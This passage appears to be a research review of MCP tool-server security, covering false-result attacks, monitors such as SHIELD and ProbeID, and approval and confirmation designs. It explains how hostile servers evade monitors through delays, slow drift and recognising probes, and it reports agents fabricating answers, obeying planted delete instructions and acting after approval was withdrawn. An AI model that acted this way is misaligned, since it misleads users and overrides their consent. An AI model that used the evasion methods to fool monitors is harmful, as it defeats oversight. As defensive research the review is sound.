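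Giving every model and variant equal weight reproduces the published average of 69.5%. Without service denial, the average is 65.8%. Counting withheld data as success therefore adds about four percentage points, too little to change the overall conclusion. The difference is larger with SHIELD, where the same calculation gives 42.9% with service denial and 35.9% without it.

For the user, a missing answer is much less dangerous than an invented one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that outright refusals from a tool mostly led agents to admit failure, while partial data led to fabricated answers in up to 38% of runs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's reply states it. An empty list is more dangerous than a stated failure because it looks like a successful search that found nothing. A benchmark could score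 an admission of missing data differently from an invented answer.

### SHIELD's three tiers

SHIELD sits between the agent and the server and reads each result before the model does. It learns what normal results look like from the early calls, then checks later results in three tiers:

1. **Structural checks** look for an empty reply where earlier replies had content, fields that have suddenly gone blank, and a reply that leaves out the item the agent asked about. They also look for field names on a list of known warning signs.
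2. **Statistical checks** flag numbers far outside the early range, fields that have appeared or disappeared, and an unusual number of records.
3. **A semantic check** asks a language model to compare the result with an honest earlier one, the user's goal and the requested item. The model labels the result clean, suspicious or compromised.

When a tier raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the result and sends the agent an error instead. This reduced the average attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. Blocking worked well in financial analysis, where the rate fell from 73.8% to 28.9%, but barely helped with code repositories, where it fell from 70.0% to 64.7%. Replies about repositories are long and have many fields, which makes a small change harder to find.

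Rostamzadeh and colleagues say the 42.7% comes mainly from the first two tiers, so it's unclear how much the language model would add. They chose the first tier's warning signs using their own list of attacks, so SHIELD might do worse against an attack they hadn't thought of. Blocking a false answer also doesn't give the agent the correct one, and the results don't show how many tasks the agents could still complete with SHIELD running.

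SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results. If these errors were independent, a task with ten honest calls would have a 1 − 0.923¹⁰ ≈ 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster on particular tools, so some users would see few and others many. The false-alarm rate was 1.0% in the sessions for one variant and 15.5% in the sessions for another.

### Real data about the wrong company

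Entity spoofing was the most successful kind of false answer once SHIELD was running. Its average success rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%. In such an attack, a user might ask for one company's revenue and the server might look up another company of similar size without saying so. Every figure in the reply is real, the fields are the usual ones, and the totals add up.

The structural check would detect a reply that left out the company the user asked about, but the server can put that company's name above the other company's figures. The revenue figure is plausible, so it passes the statistical check. The language model in the third tier can compare the reply with earlier ones, but it has no record of the correct revenue, and the reply doesn't contradict itself.

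Tao and Yin give a simple example. A table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool attributes that amount to Store A. The agent can't catch the error by checking whether $450,000 is plausible. It has to go back to the original rows to see which store the number belongs to.

In Tao and Yin's main tests, a second attempt often helped because only the first result was corrupted and the agent could still reach the original table. A server that returns false results from call N onwards would also return one on the second attempt. When Tao and Yin corrupted results repeatedly, agents sometimes ran a check and still adopted the false answer.

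Comparing each reply with the request can catch careless substitutions. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests whether every record in a list meets the agent's filter. That would catch a reply about the wrong company if the reply named that company, but not if it was falsely labelled with the name of the requested one. Honest services make similar mistakes. Of 15 public research services, 11 gave a normal-looking but wrong reply to at least one request containing a plausible error, for example by ignoring a misspelt filter.

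When such a harness relies on learned patterns, it can only warn the agent, and a warning alone may not be enough. Agents gave a wrong answer after 70.1% of warnings, but after 18.2% when the prompt also told them they could answer "cannot be determined".

### Learning from a server that may already be lying

SHIELD needs a period of correct results to learn a server's normal behavior. If an attacker waits until the sixth call to avoid an early inspection, SHIELD can compare the sixth result with five correct ones. But it learns false results as normal if the server returns them from the first call. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge both effects.

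SHIELD also learns each session's normal behaviour separately. A server that counted a user's calls across sessions could wait to return its first false result until the start of a new session, when SHIELD has nothing to compare it with. A monitor that kept its records between sessions would be harder to evade this way, but it would still need a way to tell which records came from a server that was returning correct results.

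A server can also change its results so slowly that no single step looks unusual. Suppose a navigation server adds 1% to the travel time it reports with every call. After ten calls, it reports 66 minutes for a one-hour trip. A monitor that compares each answer with the first few may eventually detect the drift, but one that keeps adding recent answers to its baseline may miss it. SHIELD reduced the success rate of continuous feature drift from 77.1% to 40.5%, but the attack did not adapt to SHIELD, and the researchers expect a patient attacker could stay below its thresholds.

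An earlier system, *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), also compares a server with its own past. It first sends the server invented requests, then runs it in isolation, and later, at regular intervals, compares its recent behaviour with its early calls. Against 16 rug-pull patterns that undefended agents never stopped, MCPShield stopped 79% to 98% on average, depending on which model judged the evidence. It also rejected 2% to 29% of honest servers.

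These results look better than SHIELD's, but they concern a more visible attack. Zhou and colleagues studied servers that ran on the user's own machine and did something harmful, such as opening files they had no reason to open. A monitor can detect that, but a remote server that reports the wrong share price leaves no such trace. The first two stages also caught most of the rug pulls, so the comparison with early calls accounts for only part of these results.

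### Asking the same questions again

*ProbeID* (October 2026) describes a system that records a tool's honest answers in advance instead of learning them from live use. It works as follows:

1. When someone admits a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid inputs from the tool's schema, called probes, and stores the answers.
2. It removes fields that change every time, such as timestamps, and puts the rest into a standard form.
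3. Later, it sends some or all of the same probes again and compares the new answers with the stored ones.
4. It gives each pair of answers a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and refuses the tool if the average is too high.

For a single server, the limit is s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m), where s is the average distance between two sets of answers recorded at admission, m is the number of probes, and δ is the accepted chance of error, which the researchers set at 0.05. Including s allows for a tool's normal variation. For a tool that always gives the same answers, s is 0 and the limit is 0.06 with 512 probes, 0.24 with 32 and 0.51 with seven. With one probe, the limit is 1.36, which no distance can exceed, so ProbeID accepts the tool whatever it answers.

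The distance can be the share of the reply that changed, or it can be 1 if anything changed and 0 otherwise. The 0-or-1 measure needs fewer probes for tools that always answer the same way, but it can count nearly every reply as different when a tool's answers are noisy.

The researchers tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing four servers with altered copies that had the same definitions. They repeated each call on the original server to see which answers were false. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 answers they could check were false, and these affected 15 of the 16 tasks. With all of ProbeID's probes, 20 of 1,159 answers were false, and these affected nine tasks. ProbeID refused another 102 calls, and none when the servers were unaltered.

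The model that graded the agent's work counted every task as a success, with or without the false answers, so a company that judged its agents only by completed tasks would not have noticed them.

The protection required 126,428 probe calls for 16 tasks. The simpler distance, with at most 32 probes per check, needed 8,412 calls and let through a similar number of false answers. On a fast local server, 512 probes take less than a second, but checking a remote weather tool with 96 probes took about four minutes.

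### What changed in 77 days

The researchers also recorded 59 tools on 16 public servers and repeated the same probes eleven times over 77 days. They used only tools that read data, because repeating a probe on a tool that sends or deletes things would have real effects. They chose well-known servers that needed no login, so the results may not apply to MCP servers in general.

Seven of the 59 tools (12%) changed their answers by more than their normal variation, after the researchers set aside three apparent changes caused by their own equipment. The version number stayed the same in every case:

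- Three weather tools changed because the weather did.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted steadily, from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55. The researchers attribute this to the service behind it, but don't know what changed there.
- Three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. A dependency had probably updated, and the only difference was the wording of error messages.

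None of this is evidence of an attack.

The researchers then applied one fixed rule to the last set of answers, using the simpler distance and at most 32 probes. The rule refused four tools and accepted 55. Three of the refused tools were among the seven that had changed, and the fourth was a false alarm caused by a timeout. Of the four changed tools that the rule accepted, three had only one recorded probe. The other tool's answers had varied so much at admission that its limit was too high for the change to exceed.

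### Changes that the probes never reach

More probes don't help if none touches the part of the tool that changed. In the agent test, all the remaining false answers came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix the user has already stored. ProbeID's probes referred to matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered servers both returned an error. The other tool converts several measurements at once, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which used an altered conversion.

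A server can also falsify only a few of its answers. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the researchers altered about one answer in twenty. ProbeID accepted 14 of 22 local tools with this change even after 512 probes, because the average distance stayed below the limit. The researchers then devised stricter limits, which caught all of these tools. However, the stricter limit on how much of a reply could change also rejected every legitimate update that altered an answer.

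Probes have to stay secret, because a server that recognises them can return correct results for them and false results for other calls. Sending a random sample of the probes at each check helps, but in the agent test ProbeID sent the whole collection every time, so a patient operator could record it. If a server only counts calls to decide when to return false results, thirty-two probes would take it past call six, so its first false result might appear during the check instead of the user's task.

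ProbeID can't see anything that never reaches the answer. A server like postmark-mcp, which secretly copied emails, would pass.

### Tools whose answers ought to change

Tools that return weather, prices, search results or inbox contents are among the most commonly used, and they are the hardest to check this way. On the noisiest weather tool, two genuine answers to the same question differed by up to 0.91 on average, so with 96 probes the limit was about 0.91 + 0.14 = 1.05. ProbeID accepted a copy of this tool that falsified every answer.

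Someone could test such a tool with questions whose answers don't change, such as a share's closing price on a past date, but a hostile server could answer those correctly and return false results only for current prices. Querying a second, independent source at the same time is a more direct check. However, it requires an extra query, honest sources sometimes differ, and two servers may get their data from the same place. For a company's internal records, there may be no second source.

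Updates can lead ProbeID to refuse even tools with stable answers. In the test with rules fixed in advance, it refused all 16 tools for which a simulated update had only reworded the error messages. It also refused five of seven local tools whose replies gained a new field. Someone then has to decide whether the new behaviour is legitimate and record a new set of answers. If the server has already turned hostile, its false answers become the standard for every later check.

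## What an approval covers, as examined in 2026

Most of the defences described so far ask someone for approval when they detect something unusual. The answer protects the user only if it applies to what the agent then does. Four studies from 2026 examined whether agent software asks for approval and whether it follows the answer. MCP's July revision changed how servers can ask.

### Five things an approval can apply to

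Suppose an agent wants to email a report to a client, and the user clicks "approve". The software could treat this as approval of any of the following:

| What the approval applies to | A later change that defeats it |
|---|---|
| The tool's name | The operator puts a different tool behind the same name |
| The tool's definition | The model calls the unchanged tool with another recipient |
| The exact arguments | The arguments name a file to attach, and someone rewrites the file |
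| The effect, meaning this exact message to these addresses | The user withdraws the approval before the message goes out |
| The effect and the state of the world when the call runs | None of the above, if the check covers the right facts |

MCPoison got past an approval that covered only a name. Approving a pinned tool definition is stricter, but it doesn't cover who receives an email. Approving the exact arguments prevents the model from changing the recipients afterwards, but a server like postmark-mcp can still add a blind copy after it receives the call. Approving the effect would rule out the blind copy, but someone other than the server's operator would have to check the message that is sent.

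Users also have to answer more often when approvals are stricter. Someone who approves one exact message is asked again for the next one, whereas approving the tool by name means never being asked again. Broad permissions are popular largely for this reason.

### Seventeen flaws in three products

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws that a vendor has fixed) for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In each case, the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover.

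In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action. OpenClaw, for example, showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In Claude Code, a user could approve a plugin at one fixed version and get the newest code from a branch with the same name. In the other five cases, which include MCPoison, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. Someone could rewrite an approved script before OpenClaw ran it, or the operator could tighten a policy while an approved action was still waiting in a queue.

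Thirteen of the advisories come from OpenClaw, and the collection includes only flaws with a public notice and a fix, so it can't show how common either problem is. It does suggest that checking again later is only part of the solution, since most of these approvals were too loose from the start.

### Checking authority when the effect happens

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The commit is the last moment at which a system can still withhold an effect, such as just before a mail service accepts a message. At that moment, the service must have a complete justification for the exact effect. For the emailed report, this could mean:

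- The user's approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on still hold, so the report is still the version the user saw.
- Any earlier step it was waiting for, such as a legal review, is complete.
- The outgoing message is the one the user approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the task that the message belongs to.

All of these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the user approves sending version 7 of a report. A colleague then edits the report, and the user approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks the conditions separately would find one approval that is still in force (for version 7) and another that matches the current report (for version 8), so it would send version 8, which no valid approval covers. The correct rule is ∃J ∀s (one approval meets every condition), where J is an approval and s is a condition, but the faulty program checks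 ∀s ∃J (each condition is met by some approval).

The service has to check the approval and act on it in one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse in between. If one service stores approvals and another sends the mail, the first can issue a single-use reservation for the exact message. The reservation expires soon, but until then it stays valid even if the user withdraws the approval.

To see whether agents would notice such changes without this check, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local services. The prompt permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. These are the runs in which it completed the task without authority:

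| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests. The no-signal column overstates the models' carelessness, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, they could have discovered it with their ordinary tools, but the four models with complete results each still went ahead in 8 to 13 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that regularly used the status tool.

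When the service itself made the check, no unauthorised change went through, but the design guaranteed this because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. A coding experiment in which someone silently withdrew the agent's permission to publish is more informative. With the check in place, the three strongest models published nothing to the live site in 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, they went on to publish to a test site, which their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

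Commit-time authorization assumes that the service performing the action is trustworthy and that someone has listed every fact the approval depends on. Under MCP, that service is often the tool's own server. The operator of a server like postmark-mcp could omit the check, so the method helps when approvals or data change but not when the server becomes malicious.

### Whether agent software executes what the user approved

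Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten runtimes, the software that runs an agent's cycle of model and tool calls. They paused a run for approval, approved the call, and tried to change it before it executed. They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms:

- Three passed: OpenAI's Agents SDK, the code approval in Microsoft's AutoGen, and MCP's Python development kit.
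- Google's ADK passed in part. It rejected changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made directly in its stored session data.
- Four failed: LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and a mechanism in CrewAI.

LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved run when it resumes. If the user approves an email to a colleague, someone with access to the saved run can replace the address, and the original approval then sends the email to the new address. An attacker who only controls a web page would not normally have that access, which makes the problem less urgent. In CrewAI, a later piece of the developer's code can change arguments that an earlier piece approved. Kodathala and colleagues rate this gap as low severity.

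Five mechanisms also allowed an approval to be reused. Restoring an earlier saved state and resuming it ran the approved call again, so one approval could result in two emails. Kodathala and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so the counts mostly describe libraries that developers build on, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

The MCP kit's pass also guarantees less than it appears to. The arguments stay on the server, so nobody else can swap them, but the server also writes the question the user sees. In one test, the user saw identical questions for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments went through when the user accepted.

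### A card that the agent cannot write

Kodathala and colleagues borrow their solution from European payment rules, under which the code that a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee on the screen. Their system, ASU (Agent Step-Up), is a gateway on a separate machine that the agent can't control. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, stores it and computes its hash.
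3. The gateway produces a card from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. The card lists every recipient. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that includes the hash.
5. The gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, nothing runs.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves this out of its description of the email. Kodathala and colleagues tested this case on 15 language models acting as approvers, as models already do in some products. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attack examples, the card raised the share of refusals from 30% to 98%.

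The models also refused 16% of harmless requests on the card and none from the description. The test setup caused most of these refusals, since 88 of 103 cited placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies.

No people took part, so it is unknown whether users would read the card as carefully as the models did. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible. This approver was fooled in 54% of cases when it saw a forged explanation, with or without the rest of the card, and in 5% when the explanation was removed. The models did about equally well with and without the explanation, so the explanation may matter only for people who skim.

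Using a phone added no measurable protection over a trustworthy dialog on the user's computer, though the tests never included an attacker who controlled that computer's display. ASU would also have missed the blind copies that postmark-mcp sent if the gateway had passed the approved call to that package, because the extra recipient was not in the call. ASU could have prevented the copies only if the gateway had sent the email itself.

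### When neither the host nor the server asks

These designs help only when the host or the server asks the user for approval. A server can ask through a feature called elicitation, in which the host relays the server's question to the user. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often either one asks for approval of destructive tools, which they define as tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

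They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. Two models labelled the tools, a third settled disagreements, and human reviewers agreed with the labels on how a tool confirms in 58 of 60 cases. Their estimates for all destructive tools are:

| What the server does before acting | Share of tools |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
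| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but proceeds if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the top two rows is much less certain.

A confirmation step gives little protection if the model can supply the confirmation itself. In a live test, a tool that lists the user's notes also returned a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four of five low-cost models deleted it in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. Some versions of the server required the model to set a confirmation value. When the planted text didn't mention this value, the models still set it and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

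Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default. These include all 16 kits, which leave approval to the developer, though 12 of them offer a way to add it. The finished applications better reflect what users encounter, and 16 of the 25, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat, had no default approval step. VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed were among those that had one.

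Servers and hosts often rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. The developers of one server for mapping software turned off its confirmation by default because they expected hosts to ask. A database server asks before it deletes a database, but deletes it anyway if the host can't relay the question. This happens with Cline, where neither the server nor the host asks the user before the deletion.

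### Why the host's default matters most

Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without a person's approval. This is mostly because 16 of the 25 host applications (64%) don't require approval for such calls. Confirmation requests and refusals by the servers lowered the share by only about three percentage points.

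The share would fall only to 56.7% if every application could relay a server's question to the user, because most destructive tools never send one. It would fall to 5.4% if every application instead prompted the user before running any tool not labelled as read-only or non-destructive. MCP treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so this rule covers nearly all the tools whose developers added no label. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools wrongly labelled as read-only or non-destructive.

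The 5.4% figure holds only if servers are honest. An operator who turns hostile could add a read-only label after the user's approval, and the host would stop asking. A host that follows this rule should pin the labels too. The figure is also based only on tools that the researchers' search program flagged as possibly destructive. Adding the ones it missed raises the result to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts and kits.

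The researchers also considered having every destructive tool refuse to run unless its own question reached a person. No call would then run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal, because most hosts don't relay questions. Some refusals would come after the user had approved the call in the host, since the server can't detect that approval.

These percentages count combinations of tools and applications, not users or calls. They also depend on which applications are in the sample. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%, based on the documentation for those seven.

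### Asking people or letting calls run

One reason to ask users for approval is that only they know what they meant. In the conference example, every tool was legitimate, but a user who saw the attacker's address in the approval prompt could stop the theft. Auto-approval skips that prompt, so the user has no chance to intervene.

Many people turn on full auto-approval, and in the Anthropic figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, experienced users do so about twice as often as new users. They may have learned when they can rely on the agent, or they may have grown tired of the prompts. The figures don't show which, but either way, a defence that depends on a prompt doesn't protect users who approve everything automatically.

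The safer default that Yao and colleagues propose would make users more tired of approval prompts. Among pairs of an application and a tool that the search program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share in which the application asks for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Requests to reapprove changed servers would add more prompts. An attacker can also add prompts deliberately. In five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a single turn by the model produced 20 pending requests, and none of the seven mechanisms they could test for this limited the number. Even with ASU's limits, flooding succeeded against a simulated human approver in 45% to 60% of trials.

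Standing permissions reduce the number of prompts, but they make a careless approval more harmful. ASU lets a user allow similar calls to the same recipient. When an agent tried to send to a new recipient under such a permission, the feature cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with a simulated approver who read the approval cards, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one. The researchers chose how careless to make this approver, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

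A host could let most calls that read data run automatically and ask the user to approve calls that send, delete or pay, with every argument visible. This seems better than asking about everything or nothing, though a call that reads a web page can also send data out. A model could answer the easier approval requests. The 98% refusal rate on ASU's cards is encouraging, but the attacks were fixed examples, and attackers who adapt have beaten other defences that did well on fixed attacks.

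Approval settings also have to cover every route to an action. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with malicious skills. In 11 open-source agents, they found 104 flaws that let text in a skill run commands, read or change files, or contact an outside address. Eight of the agents had configurable approval settings, which applied to 89 of the flaws. With the strictest settings that still worked without a person present, 31 of the 89 (35%) remained exploitable.

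Nobody answered a prompt in these tests, so they can't show that people approve harmful requests. The 31 flaws survived because some routes through the software bypassed the approval policy and some policies left out the operation involved, so even a vigilant user would have had no request to refuse. Wang and colleagues saw explicit blocking in only some of the other 58, so those can't all be counted as successes for the settings. They used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a model that resists instructions in skills better would probably have triggered fewer of the flaws.

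### How servers ask under the July 2026 revision

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, meaning a server no longer has to remember earlier requests from the same client. With this change, a server may ask the user something only while handling a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended but did not require. A question therefore always follows from something the user or the agent started, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it announced the release candidate in May.

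Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes the new exchange:

1. The client sends a call, such as one to delete three files.
2. The server replies that it needs input. It includes a question for the user and can add a piece of text, called the request state, that records where it stopped.
3. The host gets the user's answer and sends the original call again with the answer and the unchanged request state.
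4. The server completes the call or asks again.

The request state passes through the client, where someone could alter it or save it for later. If it affects what a caller may do, the server MUST protect it against tampering. The server SHOULD also tie it to the user, a short expiry time and a hash of the call's main arguments, so that approval to delete three files can't be used to delete three others. But this is only a recommendation, and the same approval could still be used twice before it expires, so a server that needs single use has to enforce that itself.

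Every request now lists what the client supports, so a server can check at each call whether the host can relay a question. If the host can't, the server must not send one. Yao and colleagues point out that the specification leaves open whether the server should then refuse or proceed, and that choice makes the database server dangerous.

### State, long tasks and tool lists

Servers that need to keep state between calls now return a handle, a short identifier that the model includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol's example is a shopping basket. Handles make the state visible to the model, but they can make approval prompts less informative. Suppose an email server has one tool that creates a draft and another that sends it. The prompt for the second tool might show only the draft's identifier. Even an approval of the exact arguments would cover whatever the draft contains when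 the server sends it, including anything added after the user approved. The host would have to fetch the draft and show it for the user to see its contents before approving.

An optional extension for long-running work can also lengthen the time between approval and effect. It lets the server answer a call with a task that finishes later, and the server decides when to do this. The effect may happen hours after the user's approval, which makes a check at the time of the effect more useful.

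Under the Model Context Protocol, requests over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, which is meant to let gateways authorise calls without reading the main message. A gateway that reads only the name can block an email tool but can't distinguish between recipients. Servers can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but the specification advises against this for personal information, which would include most email addresses.

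The revision also stops servers from offering different tools on different connections, according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes. A server may still change its tools over time and offer different tools to callers with different permissions, so a difference between two users' lists doesn't prove wrongdoing. Because the opening handshake is gone, a host also has no fixed moment at the start of a connection to compare tool definitions. The sensible time to compare them is whenever the host refreshes the list.

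### Who has to do what

The revision leaves the main duties for consent divided like this:

| | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Return the request state unchanged; distrust labels from untrusted servers | Ask before calls; show the arguments; make clear which tools the model has |
| Server | Control access and check inputs; ask only during a client's request, and only in forms the host supports | Tie an answer to the user and the call; refuse when nobody can be asked |

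Akamai, a cloud and security company, says the revision stops servers from sending unsolicited questions, but argues that it leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries. It also warns about phishing through the interactive pages that servers can now display inside a host. Actions that start from such a page must go through the same consent process as any other call, so the protection again depends on whether the host prompts the user for approval.

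To help honest servers and hosts work together, Yao and colleagues suggest adding a way for a host to declare that it obtains a person's approval. A server could then refuse destructive calls only from hosts that don't declare this, which would avoid most of the needless refusals. However, the server could not verify the declaration, and a host could make it truthfully even if its user approves everything without reading.
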